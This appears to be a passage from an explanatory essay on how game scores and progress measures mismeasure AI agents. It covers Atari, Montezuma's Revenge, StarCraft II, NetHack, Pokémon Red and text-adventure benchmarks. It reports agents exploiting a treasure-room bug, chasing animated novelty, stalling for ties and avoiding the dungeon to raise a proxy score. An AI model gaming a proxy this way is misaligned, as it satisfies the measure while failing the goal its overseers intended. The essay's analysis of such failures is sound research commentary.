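The table gives average scores from Burda and colleagues and from Ecoffet and colleagues (2020). "Game knowledge" means that researchers defined the cells by the player's position and room and, in Montezuma's Revenge, also by the level and keys.

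| Method | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score only | 2,497 | 0 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | −3 |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge, no restoring | 97,728 | 20,093 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 |

Some of the high-scoring routes relied on a bug in the game. A player who completes a level of Montezuma's Revenge normally enters a treasure room for a short time and then moves on to the next level. A certain sequence of actions, which players call the "treasure room curse", lets the player stay in the room and collect gems worth 1,000 points each indefinitely. In the 2019 experiments with shrunken screens, 57 of 100 runs completed the first level, and in 51 of those the highest-scoring route used this bug.

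The program reached the treasure room by exploring, but it then preferred routes that used the fault because it kept whichever route to a cell had the higher ordinary score. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training the neural network, so the reported results don't depend on them. In runs with game knowledge, the program used the fault less because it favoured cells on the highest level reached so far.

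Even without the fault, the largest scores come mostly from repeating one level. The human world record that Ecoffet and colleagues cite is 1,219,200. In 2019, their best agent scored 18,003,200 points and completed 1,441 levels in the equivalent of 28.7 hours of play. But every level after the third is nearly identical to the third, so from then on the agent needed skill to play reliably but no longer had to explore.

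Other researchers objected to restoring the emulator to an earlier state, since a robot in the real world can't go back in time. Toromanoff and colleagues preferred to train and test under the same conditions, which they considered closer to realistic tasks. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that robots usually train in simulators anyway, and that a method should be judged by whether its final policy works when events are uncertain. They admitted a weakness they called the busy-highway problem. By saving its progress after each lucky step, the program could find a way through fast traffic that no policy could repeat safely, and discard a longer route over a bridge.

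Their 2020 paper answers much of the objection with a version that learns to walk back to a chosen cell instead of restoring the emulator. In both games, it scored far less than the version that restores the emulator, but still well above the human average. However, it relied on game knowledge, because people had already decided that rooms and keys were worth tracking.

### Playing without the score

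In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 54 games and simulations, 48 of them Atari games. They rewarded the agents only for errors in predicting what would happen next, and used the score only afterwards, to see how well the agents had played.

They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the goal. In Breakout, for example, an agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive will learn to score highly. Without the signal, dying is just another event that takes the agent back to the start.

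The curious agents scored more than random play in 75 percent of the Atari games with one way of summarising the screen, and in 70 percent with the other. In some games they scored comparably to agents trained on the score itself. In a larger experiment, an agent playing Super Mario Bros. reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both sides in Pong, the rallies became so long that the emulator broke down and began cycling through background colours.

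Burda and colleagues suggest that game design explains why agents that seek novelty also score points. Designers arrange games so that players see new things as they progress, and they tend to award points along the same path. An agent looking for new sights would then collect points as a by-product. This seems plausible, since arcade designers wanted players to pay for another game and so had reason to put something interesting just beyond the place where most players died.

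The study doesn't test this suggestion, and its account of Breakout is consistent with a simpler explanation. Each brick the agent removes makes the pattern less familiar, while losing the last life brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Staying alive therefore leads to novelty, and it also earns points. That could happen even in a game that wasn't carefully designed. Comparing levels made by designers with randomly arranged ones would help distinguish the two explanations. Beating random play is also a low standard, and the curious agents failed to meet it in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

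The agents showed no sign of the noisy TV problem in these games, so the researchers built a test for it. They put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The agent took much longer to learn to reach the goal, although it sometimes succeeded eventually.

### Watching the flowers in Pokémon Red

A few years later, something very like the television appeared in an ordinary game, Pokémon Red, in which the player travels between towns, catches creatures and trains them to fight. Dharna and colleagues explain that an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it receives a major reward, such as a badge for defeating a gym leader. Leaving the first town earns no reward, even though the rest of the game depends on it.

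Peter Whidden, who trained an agent on the game, therefore rewarded it for new screens. The program kept a collection of shrunken screenshots and compared each new screen with them. If none closely matched it, the agent received a reward and the program added the screen to the collection. At first this worked well, and the agent soon found its way out of the starting room.

Once outdoors, the program stayed in one part of the town, which had animated water, flowers and people walking about. Because these all moved independently, they kept producing screens that it hadn't stored. Four people who could each stand in any of 20 places would alone create 160,000 arrangements. According to Whidden, "watching the flowers and waves" satisfied the objective better than going on a journey.

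He fixed this by raising the threshold, so a screen had to differ more from the stored ones before it counted as new. The animations no longer earned repeated rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

Suppose the flowers and people change up to 5 percent of the screen and a new street changes 40 percent. A threshold of 10 percent would separate them, but it would also ignore an opened door that changed only 2 percent of the screen, even if the door was important. Whidden could choose a good threshold because he could see what the agent was looking at and knew that it didn't matter. Dharna and colleagues point out that giving the agent a description of the scene instead of pixels would have prevented this failure, but the agent might then have found new ways to produce unusual descriptions.

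### Where these games stand in 2026

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall have both now been solved. In 2020, Go-Explore's exploring phase found routes that scored above the human reference in all 55 Atari games Ecoffet and colleagues tried. Agent57 passed the human reference across the Atari games at about the same time, though mostly without sticky actions.

Researchers still use both games to compare exploration methods. *TopoExplore* (July 2026) tests a new exploration signal against Go-Explore in both. In Montezuma's Revenge it allows 60 million frames per run, slightly more than Go-Explore needed on average to complete the first level when given knowledge of the game. It turns sticky actions off and reads the level, room, keys and position from the console's memory. It also copies Go-Explore's settings for choosing where to explore next, which give extra weight to having more keys. The program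 therefore starts with a hint that keys are valuable, whereas DeepMind's 2015 agent would have had to discover this by reaching one.

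## When the score and winning part company

In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with more points has usually got further through the pyramid. In some other games, a player can finish with a low score or score highly without finishing. An agent trained on points in such a game may never learn to finish it, and ranking agents by points may place one that doesn't finish above one that does.

### Mining instead of fighting

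According to Vinyals and colleagues, the score on StarCraft II's victory screen adds up the player's unspent resources, researched upgrades, and all current units and buildings, including those under construction. Mining raises the score, and losing a unit or building lowers it. Spending leaves it unchanged, because buying a 50-mineral soldier takes 50 points off the stockpile and adds 50 points of army.

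The score leaves out the opponent. Suppose a player loses soldiers worth 1,000 points in an attack that destroys the enemy's last building. The player wins the match, but the score falls. An agent that perfectly maximised this score would probably still build an army, because it would need to protect its mines. But once the enemy was harmless, it would have a reason to leave one enemy building standing, since destroying it would end the match and the mining.

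DeepMind's agents never got that far. They played against the easiest of the game's ten built-in opponents on a single map, and matches that reached 30 minutes counted as ties. Vinyals and colleagues tried three neural network designs, with either the change in score or the final result as the reward. They ran each method 100 times with randomly chosen settings, for 600 million steps per run, which is more than six years of play at three actions a second.

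Even the best runs didn't win a match. Most agents that trained on the score kept their first workers mining and built nothing else. Agents that trained on the result didn't find a workable strategy either. The most successful one used the Terran race's ability to lift buildings into the air and moved its own out of range. The opponent struggled to destroy them within 30 minutes, so the agent got ties, worth 0, instead of losses, worth −1.

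Since no agent won with either reward, the experiment doesn't show which is better for learning to win. It is also weak evidence that pursuing the score keeps agents from winning, because these agents were bad at scoring too. More workers would have mined more minerals and raised the score. In a smaller test that rewarded only the resources collected in a limited time, just one of the network designs learned to produce extra workers. It averaged 3,978, compared with 7,566 for a professional player. The agents failed mostly because they hadn't learned enough. The result is still evidence against the idea that a reward at every step would be enough to get an agent started.

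Pang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *On Reinforcement Learning for Full-length Game of StarCraft*, trained agents that could win, so their comparison of rewards is more informative. They made the task easier by letting the program choose among short sequences of actions taken from expert replays. Every eight seconds, a controller decided whether to manage the base or the army. They trained the program against weak opponents before strong ones. The best version won 93 of 100 matches against the strongest built-in opponent that doesn't cheat.

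The score and the win rate didn't always rise together. An agent trying to improve its score could pass up an attack on the enemy's base and lose its best chance to win. The mismatch was most noticeable against weak opponents, perhaps because they do little to disrupt an agent that just keeps accumulating points.

Rewarding only the result worked well against weak opponents but relatively poorly against strong ones, because a beginner seldom beats them and so has few wins to learn from. Pang and colleagues got their best results from a reward of their own design, which counted things such as workers and soldiers during the match, then added the result at the end, with a penalty for taking too long. Another version used separate items from the game's detailed statistics, including the value of the enemy units destroyed, and did only slightly worse. So the game records information that is useful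 for learning to win, but the overall score leaves some of it out.

A win rate can be misleading too. A player wins only by destroying every enemy building, and one agent often missed a few hidden on the map. It won just 39 percent of its matches against a middling opponent, and many of the others were ties. An agent that could also send its army round a fixed list of likely positions won every match against the same opponent.

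### Staying near the surface in NetHack

NetHack players call offering the amulet, and so winning the game, "ascending". Getting that far can take hundreds of thousands of steps. A character who dies is gone for good, and the player starts again in a new dungeon. In NetHack 3.6, the score that researchers compare instead is a running total:

score = 4E + B + G + 50(d − 1) + 1,000k

Here E is the character's experience points, which come mostly from killing monsters. B covers smaller bonuses, G is the gold gained since the start, and d is the deepest level reached. The last term adds 1,000 points for each level reached below the 20th, with k ranging from 0 to 10.

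This formula gives very few points for going down the first twenty levels. Going from level 1 to level 10 earns 450 points in total. Killing a monster worth 12 experience points earns 48, about as much as reaching one new level, and fighting a familiar monster may be safer than entering an unfamiliar level. Each new level below level 20 earns 1,050 points, but a character has to survive the first twenty levels to get there.

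People who win NetHack tend to have very high scores. In *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) found that 20,000 winning human games averaged 6.98 million points. They give the lowest possible winning score as 12,200, which is the score for reaching level 45 and earning nothing else. A program can score more than that without coming close to winning.

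The challenge was a competition attached to a large machine learning conference, and it drew 631 submissions. Teams could train an agent or write a program by hand. The organisers ranked entries first by the number of ascensions, the real goal of the game, then by median score, then by mean score. Nobody ascended, so the median score decided the order.

Each entry had to play many kinds of character, including weak ones such as tourists and healers. Ranking entries by median score gave teams a strong reason to concentrate on the weak characters. Suppose one agent scores 2,000 points in each of ten games, while another scores 1,500 in six and 100,000 in four. The first has the higher median, 2,000 to 1,500, but the second averages 40,900 and has probably come much closer to winning.

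Some teams kept their characters on the early levels, where the monsters are less dangerous. Two entries that used neural networks, including the best of that kind, appear from their records to have tried to stay on the first level, although their characters sometimes fell through a hole or teleported by accident. Hambro and colleagues think this contributed to the large number of characters that starved, because characters that don't explore run out of food quickly. Some programs also quit a game once they had scored enough, which saved testing time. Because the ranking used medians, more points in a game that was already going well would hardly have mattered.

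Hand-written programs took the top three places. The winner, AutoAscend, had separate routines for exploring, fighting, eating and healing, and rules for when one should interrupt another. Its median score was 5,300, nearly three times that of the best entry with a neural network, which used the network only for fighting and hand-written rules for the rest. Hambro and colleagues considered 5,300 barely above a beginner's score. About one in twenty of AutoAscend's Valkyries, a strong type of character, scored over 30,000, more than twice the lowest winning score, but only about as many reached level 10.

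The organisers concluded that many teams had raised their scores "at the expense of progressing into the dungeon", and suggested that future contests might count achievements along the way. They also maintained that the score generally corresponds to good play. The two statements are compatible. Most people who play NetHack are trying to win, so a high score is a sign that they got far, but it was a much poorer sign of progress for teams that were trying to raise the score itself.

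Researchers nonetheless kept using the score. In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) trained neural networks to copy AutoAscend's moves from more than 100,000 recorded games, and judged the results by mean and median score. Their best network scored higher than earlier ones but well below AutoAscend, whose makers had built it for a contest that was ultimately decided by score.

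The choice of average also affects how good AutoAscend looks. In an earlier collection of about 110,000 games, its mean score was 10,105 and its median 5,422. In Piterbarg and colleagues' collection, the median was nearly the same, at 5,147, but the mean was 8,166. They attribute the lower mean to a setting that stops a game after too many consecutive key presses that don't advance it.

### From points to the chance of winning

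*BALROG* replaced NetHack's score in 2024 because the score didn't reflect progress well enough. The replacement uses records of human games to estimate how often players who reached a given dungeon level, or a given experience level, went on to win. An agent receives the higher of the two estimates, on a scale from 0 for a new character to 100 for one that wins the game.

Killing weak monsters on the first level now helps an agent only if it raises the character's experience level, and even then very little, because few people with a low-level character go on to win. The best model in the 2024 tests, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.5 percent. Roughly, this means that people who got as far as it did seldom went on to win, not that it got 1.5 percent of the way through the dungeon.

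The estimate would be less reliable for an agent that ran straight for the stairs. People who reach level 10 have usually picked up armour and weapons on the way, which raises their chances of winning. An agent could arrive with almost nothing and get the same estimate, although it would probably die within a few turns.

The 2024 results are a poor guide to what models can do now, because newer models have long since replaced the ones tested. People still use the benchmark, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) sets it as a practical exercise for readers learning to build agents.

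### Finishing a story without all its points

In *TextQuests*, Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 25 of Infocom's text adventures. They consider the games' points a weak proxy for progress, because the designers often used them to reward exploration or to give people a reason to play again. The Witness, a detective game, has as many as 30 endings. A player can complete either The Witness or Moonmist without getting the maximum score.

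Phan and colleagues therefore marked the puzzles and events a player must get through to finish each game. A model's progress is the largest share of these checkpoints it has completed at any point in the run. A model that completes 8 of a game's 20 checkpoints has a progress of 40 percent. It keeps that figure even if it later returns to an earlier save, which the benchmark allows at any time.

Without hints, GPT-5 made the most progress of the 2025 models, averaging 37.8 percent, but it didn't finish any of the 25 games. With Infocom's official hint booklets, it averaged 70 percent and finished five. Average progress therefore doesn't measure how many games a model can finish.

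The instructions gave finishing the game as the goal, but they also included the maximum score. A model could reasonably have inferred that points mattered and spent some of its 500 steps on things the benchmark ignored.

### Points for harmful acts

Players of Infocom games sometimes have to do something nasty to get points. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) examined the source code of 25 of these games to see how often this happens. Over six months, a group of students read more than 400,000 lines and graded each morally significant action from 1 to 3, giving theft a 2 and murder a 3.

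Expert walkthroughs take a direct route to the full score, and 17.2 percent of the actions that earned points in them were immoral by these labels. In one scene, the player gains points for gruesomely killing a lizard. Elsewhere, the player gets no points for helping an old man and loses none for blowing pepper in a butler's face. One game deducts the same number of points for torture as for ruffling a pile of leaves.

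The walkthroughs contain few unnecessary harmful acts, so careless or cruel play doesn't explain the 17.2 percent. But the label covers any action that is bad in some respect according to at least one of several ethical traditions, even if something else might justify it. The story may give the player a good reason to take some of the marked actions.

A person who kills the lizard knows it is part of a story. Hendrycks and colleagues were concerned that agents trained on many such games would learn to disregard harm, and thought people might have to rewrite the scoring by hand. The share of harmful acts in the walkthroughs doesn't show that agents would carry a disregard for harm into other settings. Within the games, the researchers used a language model's moral knowledge to steer agents away from harmful actions, and the agents did less harm without making less progress.

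By "progress", though, they meant the score. For an agent that starts with score s₀, finishes with s and could have reached a maximum of sₘ, their measure of completion was

100 × (s − s₀) / (sₘ − s₀)

A player who finished the story of Moonmist with 80 percent of the available points would count as having completed 80 percent of the game. Four years later, *TextQuests*, which shared three researchers with the earlier work, replaced this measure with checkpoints.

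*TextQuests* kept the harm labels and reports harm separately from progress. Without hints, Grok 4 made less progress than GPT-5 (31.2 percent versus 37.8 percent) and did almost twice as much harm (30.4 versus 17.2, on a scale that adds up the grades of all harmful acts). In-game points would have mixed progress and harm, since they reward some harmful acts and some harmless ones.

### Who chooses the milestones

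A researcher has to decide what counts as progress in a game, much as a designer at Infocom decided what earned points. *FlashAdventure* (2025) is a benchmark of 34 browser adventure games. Three of its authors read complete walkthroughs of each game, listed milestones, and then dropped any they couldn't agree on. Most games ended up with 4 to 12 milestones.

With so few milestones, each one has a large effect on the score. In a game with four, finding one clue might be worth 25 percent, while an hour of sensible exploration that just missed it would be worth nothing. Walkthroughs also describe the routes that people took, so an agent that finds another way to finish a game may skip milestones and appear to be doing badly until the end.

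*FlashAdventure*, a benchmark designed to measure progress through stories, relies on game points for seven of its 34 games. These seven are simulations without a clear list of steps, so the benchmark divides the score on the screen by the highest possible score.

In *FlashAdventure*, an AI model checks which milestones the agent has reached. It takes over the game where the agent stopped and looks for evidence, for example by opening a notebook to count the suspects. It usually checks the milestones in order and stops at the first one missing, so an agent that has reached the first, second and fourth of six milestones would get two sixths. The AI judge agreed with human judges 94 percent of the time over 300 games, but had more trouble when it had to count several items at once.

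*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reads the game's internal variables directly. The benchmark has 170 tasks in 34 browser games and uses 233 hand-picked variables, such as the player's position, coins, lives and checkpoints. A program can read these without mistakes, but they may not be the right ones to read. They also include the score, so a task can still be about points.

### What counts as partial progress

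*GameWorld* measures progress from a starting value to a target, so an agent that begins with 0 coins and must collect 20 is halfway there with 10. Ouyang and colleagues separately report the share of tasks completed, and found that agents often made real progress but could not complete tasks reliably.

If an agent loses all its lives, the game restarts and the agent plays on until it has used all its allowed steps, keeping its best result. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably wanted to avoid giving zero to a capable agent that made one early mistake, but the rule also helps reckless agents. Suppose a careful agent reaches 50 percent on every attempt, while a reckless one reaches 80 percent on one attempt in five and otherwise dies immediately. The reckless agent averages 16 percent per attempt, but in ten attempts it has an 89 percent chance of reaching 80 percent at least once, so its expected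 best result is about 71 percent.

Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, also count the furthest point an agent reaches, whatever happens to it afterwards. They tested models on six kinds of game that keep running while the model decides what to do. If p is the agent's best progress and R is a target for that game, the result is

100 × min(p/R, 1)

A result of 100 means that the agent reached the target, which doesn't necessarily mean it won. Two of the targets are point totals. The table shows the targets and the results of the two models with the highest averages before any extra teaching.

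| Game | Target | StartLux 27B | Clef 27B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mario | 3,200 pixels | 14.52 | 18.57 |
| Snake | 85 pieces of food | 2.35 | 22.71 |
| Tetris | 260 lines | 33.12 | 5.38 |
| Temple | 130,000 points | 37.16 | 5.09 |
| River | 11,000 points | 3.37 | 9.51 |
| Bird | 25 pipes | 9.20 | 36.80 |
| Average | | 16.62 | 16.34 |

StartLux leads by a small margin that depends on the targets. Raising the Tetris target from 260 lines to 280 would reduce both models' Tetris results by 7 percent. StartLux's average would fall more, because Tetris is one of its best games, and Clef would lead by 16.28 to 16.23. This assumes that no single game of Tetris had already passed 260 lines. Pan and colleagues note that putting the games on a common scale doesn't make them equally difficult, so an average like this can compare models only roughly.

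Progress measures can also fail as scores do. In Mario, the measure is distance travelled, so an agent that jumps into a pit just before the end of the level does almost as well as one that finishes. An agent trained on this measure would gain little by avoiding the pit. The benchmarks mostly use these measures to assess agents trained on something else, so this is less of a danger for now. But Hambro's NetHack teams show that a measure can influence play even when no one trains on it, because people adjust their programs to rank well.

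### A race judged by checkpoints

*PlayCraft* (Cheng, 2026) includes a racing game called Desert Racing, which ranks runs by laps completed instead of points. It breaks ties by the number of checkpoints cleared, and then by speed. The agent in CoastRunners would have had no reason to circle in the lagoon under this rule, as long as the program counted each checkpoint only once per lap.

To draw learning curves, Cheng reduced each run to a single number, the checkpoints cleared divided by the time spent racing. This number usually agrees with the objective. Every run lasts at most 60 seconds, and if two runs last that long, the one with more checkpoints has the higher number.

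A score measured in checkpoints per second could favor the wrong car if a race ended early, for instance because of a crash. A car that cleared 6 checkpoints in 60 seconds would score 0.1. A car that cleared 4 in 30 seconds and then crashed would score 0.13, despite covering less of the track. An agent trained on this score might learn to drive fast and then crash on purpose before a slow part of the course. Multiplying the laps and checkpoints by large fixed amounts and subtracting the time would preserve the intended order.

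Cheng judged the other nine games by their final score. The project's purpose was to improve the games themselves, so one AI agent played each game repeatedly and another revised it to give players more to learn. In Drone Delivery, the playing agent completed two deliveries with less damage than on its previous attempt but got the same score. After it reported that flying better earned nothing extra, the revised game gave bonuses for low damage and remaining battery power. Researchers ruled out this kind of repair when they decided to use commercial games exactly as they found them.

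## What an Atari score says about skill

Atari games award points on very different scales, so measuring how well an agent plays them in general requires converting its scores to a common scale and then summarising dozens of them in one or two numbers.

### The tester's scale

The usual scale is the human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

For Breakout, Toromanoff and colleagues list 1.5 points for random play and 30.5 for the human. DeepMind's 2013 agent averaged 168, so its normalised score is

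100 × (168 − 1.5) / (30.5 − 1.5) = 574%

The agent beat random play at Breakout by nearly six times as many points as one person did. This doesn't mean the agent was nearly six times as good as that person. Once the ball gets behind the wall, it clears many bricks by itself, so a modest difference in skill can become a large difference in points.

The human baseline for Atari scores comes from a professional games tester who played for DeepMind's 2015 study. The tester practised each game for about two hours and then played it around 20 times with the sound off, and the researchers averaged the scores. These averages are a fair measure of a capable newcomer, but they show little about what people can do with more practice. Toromanoff and colleagues call them a beginner's baseline. Yet researchers came to describe agents that scored above the tester's average as "superhuman".

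The scale also produces extreme percentages in games where the tester hardly beat random play. In Video Pinball, random play scores 15,721 points and the tester scored 17,668, so a lead of 1,947 points counts as 100%. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested an agent with clipped rewards that scored 309,942, or about 15,100%.

### World records as the reference

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed replacing the tester's score in the formula with the world record. They found records for 58 of their 61 games on the Twin Galaxies website on 25 July 2019. On this scale, the Breakout agent's score drops from 574% to 19%, and the Video Pinball agent's from 15,100% to 0.3%.

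On the tester's scale, the records have a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a leading method at the time, had a seemingly superhuman median of about 200% on that scale, but its median on the record scale was 4.2%. In half the games, it covered no more than 4.2% of the distance from random play to the record. It beat the record in two games.

Toromanoff and colleagues were right to object to the word "superhuman", but a human record is a harsh standard because it is the best single game anyone has submitted, whereas researchers report an agent's average over many games. An agent exactly as good as the record holder would normally average less than 100% of the record.

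Some records are the highest score the game allows. Breakout's is 864, the total for clearing both walls, so no agent can beat it. In Pitfall, even a perfect agent would reach only 98% on the record scale, because the record of 114,000 includes the 2,000 points that every player starts with, and an agent gets no reward for those.

### Which records count

When human records are used as a reference, its reliability depends on the people who check them. In January 2018, a year and a half before Toromanoff and colleagues compiled their table, Twin Galaxies removed every score by Todd Rogers, one of the best-known Atari record holders. The dispute was over his time of 5.51 seconds in the racing game Dragster. According to Kotaku, the staff decided unanimously after an analysis of the game's software. Guinness World Records, which relied on Twin Galaxies to check video game scores, then withdrew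 his title for the longest-standing video game record.

Dragster isn't in the table, and any scores he had in the other games should have been removed from the website by July 2019. Atari Compendium's *ATARI VCS/2600 Scoreboard*, an independent list of records, reports that Twin Galaxies banned another player in December 2019. The site's owner accuses him of setting scores on the wrong versions of several games, including Pitfall, which is in the table. The Pitfall reference score is still valid even if the accusation is true, because 114,000 is the maximum and the scoreboard credits it to somebody else. Neither case identifies a false number in the table, though the second leaves some doubt about games that the owner doesn't name.

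One or two false records would barely change a median over 58 games. They matter more when researchers count the records an agent has broken, because an agent can beat the genuine record for a game and still fall short of the inflated one.

Honest records cause more trouble because they keep changing and the record-keepers follow different rules. The table compares some of the 2019 references with the scoreboard from late 2025. The last column shows what an agent that matched the 2019 record would score against the newer list.

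| Game | 2019 reference | 2025 scoreboard | 2019 record on the 2025 scale |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gravitar | 162,850 | 1,673,950 | 10% |
| Krull | 104,100 | 1,006,680 | 10% |
| Bank Heist | 82,058 | 199,978 | 41% |
| Frostbite | 454,830 | 1,106,790 | 41% |
| Atlantis | 10,604,840 | 8,036,100 | 132% |
| Seaquest | 999,999 | 537,170 | 186% |

Atari Compendium accepts only games played on original consoles, and it allows leeching but not glitches. Its Krull record relied heavily on leeching. Toromanoff and colleagues found their agent collecting the same points over and over in several games, including Krull. Whether that counts as bad play or the start of a record attempt depends partly on whose rules apply. The Seaquest figure from 2019 is another ceiling, because the game ends at 999,999 points, according to TASVideos' *Seaquest*. An agent with 600,000 points would hold the record on one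 list and have 60% of the record on the other.

Twin Galaxies keeps separate records for cartridges and emulators, and it has accepted scores that few people would call normal play. Its *William Rosa & Other Recent Extraordinary Atari 2600 Record Breakers* (2018) praises Glen Sampson, apparently the same player who reproduced the Q\*bert bug on his own console, for reaching the maximum of 999 in Shark Attack by finding a way to remove all the enemies. The next best score, by ordinary play, was 162. Shark Attack isn't in the 2019 table, but if it were, an agent that scored 162 would get about 16%.

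### How long the agent may play

In Atlantis and Enduro, a competent agent never dies. Its score is roughly its scoring rate multiplied by the minutes allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives it about six times as many points as a five-minute limit. Researchers used both limits, so their published scores in such games were not comparable.

A time limit can hide differences between strong agents even when everyone uses the same one. Toromanoff and colleagues found that Rainbow and two other leading agents had almost identical published scores in Atlantis and Video Pinball because all of them were still playing when time ran out. The small remaining differences came from chance.

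Published results have also contained mistakes about the time limit. PPO had the highest published score in Atlantis, 2,311,815, but Toromanoff and colleagues thought it almost certainly wrong because no agent could score that much in half an hour. The published results for C51, one of the methods that Rainbow combines, contained the same mistake, and its researchers later published a correction.

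Time limits are particularly unfair on the record scale, because people set many of the records over several hours. William Rosa played Asteroids for 40 hours to set the record of 10,506,650. Under a 30-minute limit, an agent that scored at his average rate would have about 131,000 points, or 1.2% of the record after subtracting the random-play score from both.

Toromanoff and colleagues therefore dropped the usual limit from their proposed standard, which they named SABER. It keeps only their 100-hour ceiling and their stop for games that get stuck, and it fixes several settings that had varied between papers:

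- Sticky actions are on, at a rate of one in four.
- The agent can choose from all 18 joystick actions, including those that do nothing in a particular game.
- The agent gets no signal when it loses a life.
- Researchers report the average of 100 consecutive training episodes at fixed points, and not the score of the best agent that appeared during training.

These settings greatly affect scores. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with most of them but kept the 30-minute limit, its median on the record scale fell from 4.2% to 2.6%. The drop was almost as large as the difference between Rainbow and DeepMind's 2015 agent under equal conditions. Someone who compared a new agent with an old published score could easily mistake a change of settings for a better algorithm, or miss a better algorithm because the settings had changed.

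They then measured the retrained Rainbow with three different limits:

| Time allowed | Median on the record scale | Mean | Records beaten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| No usual limit | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |

The median hardly changes with the time limit, so a shortage of time doesn't explain why the typical score was so far below the record. In most games the agent died, got stuck or scored slowly. But the number of records beaten depends almost entirely on the time limit.

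Rainbow-IQN, Toromanoff and colleagues' improved agent, was still scoring in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids after 100 hours. They recorded these scores as infinite and counted each as 200% of the record when calculating the mean. Rainbow-IQN played Asteroids indefinitely in all five of its training runs, and ordinary Rainbow did so in none of its five, so the long test showed a real difference between them.

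Scores are harder to compare between people and programs after a hundred hours of play, because a human record holder has to stay awake. Atari Compendium lets players pause so that its records reflect high scores rather than endurance, but even with breaks, 40 hours of Asteroids takes stamina that a program doesn't need.

Stamina doesn't fully explain the gap between human records and agents' scores. The top Video Pinball score on the scoreboard is 91,862,206, from a game of about 12 hours, or roughly 3.8 million points every half hour. The agent that got 15,100% on the tester's scale scored 309,942 in at most 30 minutes. If its games lasted the full 30 minutes, the human scored about twelve times as fast.

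### One figure for 57 games

Averaging raw points across games would be almost useless. Pong scores range from −21 to 21, while Chopper Command scores go up to 999,900 (Fan, 2021, *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*). An agent that improved by 1 percent of the range in Chopper Command would add about 10,000 points to the total, more than 200 times the range of Pong.

Normalising the scores reduces this problem without removing it. The world records have a median of 4,400% on the tester's scale, but their mean is 99,300%. That mean reflects the tester's low score at Video Pinball more than human ability at Atari. The Video Pinball record comes to 4.6 million percent and accounts for about 85% of the mean. Without that game, the mean falls to about 14,700%.

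Extreme results don't affect a median, so it can hide failures. With 57 games, the median is the 29th result in order, so an agent could score zero in 28 games without lowering it. Fan adds that researchers can raise a median by tuning their agent for the games near the middle.

A third method caps each result, counting any score above the human reference as 100% and any score below random play as 0%. The average then measures how close the agent is to matching the reference in every game, and a huge score in one game can't make up for a failure in another.

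These three invented agents, each playing five games, show how much the choice matters:

| Agent | Normalised scores (%) | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 20, 20, 50, 60, 5,000 | 1,030 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 10, 10, 300, 300, 400 | 204 | 300 | 64 |
| C | 101, 105, 110, 120, 130 | 113 | 110 | 100 |

Agent A has the best mean score, B the best median and C the best capped mean, so the lab behind any of them could truthfully announce the best result so far.

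When researchers capped scores at the human reference, Agent57 had a higher mean than MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game. Without the cap, MuZero had the higher mean and median, as Fan reports. DeepMind built Agent57 to pass the human reference in every game, and the capped mean is the right measure of that. It is a poor measure of which agent plays best in the games where both pass the reference, because it treats 101% and 10,000% as the same.

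Fan recommends reporting the mean and the median together. Toromanoff and colleagues prefer the median and a count of the games in each of five bands: failing (below 1% of the record), poor (below 10%), medium (below 50%), fair (below 100%) and superhuman. Most of Rainbow's and Rainbow-IQN's results were in the bottom two bands. Another common remedy is the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. It would exclude Video Pinball's score of 4.6 million percent but use far more of the data than the median does.

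None of these summaries removes the effect of luck in training. Rainbow-IQN beat Rainbow under SABER by 3.13% to 2.83%, but Toromanoff and colleagues ran only one full set of training runs for each agent, because a set took about a year of computing on one graphics processor. On the 14 games they repeated five times, the median had a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points between runs. A 0.3-point lead from a single set is weak evidence by itself, although Rainbow-IQN also stayed ahead throughout training.

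The full table of scores is still the best answer to most of these problems. It is long and dull, but it shows whether an agent's average comes from 50 games or from one.

### After Agent57

In 2020, Agent57 beat the human tester's score in all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It needed about 100 billion frames of training, which Fan converts to 52.7 years of play. The tester had practised for two hours, but had years of experience with other games. Fan remarks that nobody can have played for 52.7 years straight before setting an Atari record, because the games weren't yet that old.

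*GDI* (Fan, Xiao and Huang, 2021) reported an agent that trained on 200 million frames, or about 38 days of play, and beat 22 human world records. Its mean score on the tester's scale was 9,621% and its median was 1,146%. The method adjusts how the agent explores during training, so that it spends more time on the kinds of play it learns most from. Beating 22 records after so little practice is a much stronger result than passing the tester, although 38 days is still far more practice than the tester had.

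On the record scale, Fan and colleagues' agent had a mean of 154%, compared with 126% for Agent57. Fan and colleagues' agent fell short of the record in 35 of the 57 games, but very high scores in some of the others pulled up its mean. A mean above 100% therefore doesn't show that an agent usually beats the best human players. MuZero had a much higher median than their agent on the tester's scale, but a lower one on the record scale. Fan argued in his review for judging agents by records broken and by the amount of training, and he had led the work on the agent that did best by those measures. That connection is relevant, though his case for the measures is still a good one.

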